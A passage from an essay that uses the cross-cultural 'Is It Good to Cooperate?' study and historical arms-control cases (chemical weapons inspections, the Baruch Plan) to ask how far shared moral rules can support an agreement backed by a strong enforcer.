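Treaties mostly record what governments will accept. Anthropologists can ask whether ordinary people in different cultures share any moral rules. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse did this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

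- helping your family
- helping your group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

The researchers searched ethnographic descriptions of 60 societies, containing more than 600,000 words, for passages about whether people thought such behaviour was good or bad. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others.

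This is striking support for the idea that people with different religions and ways of life share some basic rules. Respect for property is especially relevant because a partition depends on it. However, the researchers did not find evidence of all seven rules in every society. Where evidence of a rule is missing, the people may not have held it, or the ethnographer may not have written about it. The figure of 961 out of 962 counts moral judgements in the texts, so it doesn't mean that 99.9 per cent of people agree.

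People can also follow these rules and still go to war. They can respect their neighbours' property and admire a raid on a foreign village. Two of the seven rules, bravery and loyalty to the group, may encourage such a raid. B needs A's people to respect the property of outsiders they will never meet, and morality in a small society is much less often tested in that way. The study doesn't measure how people rank the rules when the rules conflict, or whether people would let an outsider enforce them.

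### Agreement gets harder as enforcement gets stronger

The historical cases only partly support the argument for seeking a minimal agreement. Rivals can often agree on the wording of a narrow rule, but the strongest are reluctant to let anyone else decide whether to punish them. Chemical weapons inspections show that governments can overcome this reluctance, at least when they have little use for what they are giving up. The Baruch Plan suggests that they are much less likely to do so for a weapon that might decide a war.

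The cases conflict on whether the parties' reasons for agreeing matter. Maritain thought people could cooperate on a list of rights without agreeing on why they accepted it. In 1946, the reasons mattered a great deal, because a government that supported a ban to embarrass its rival did not intend to keep it. Such motives would matter less once an unbeatable enforcer was running, but the parties would still need to trust one another enough to build it. None of these cases tests such an enforcer, because every institution in them relied on its strongest members for force.
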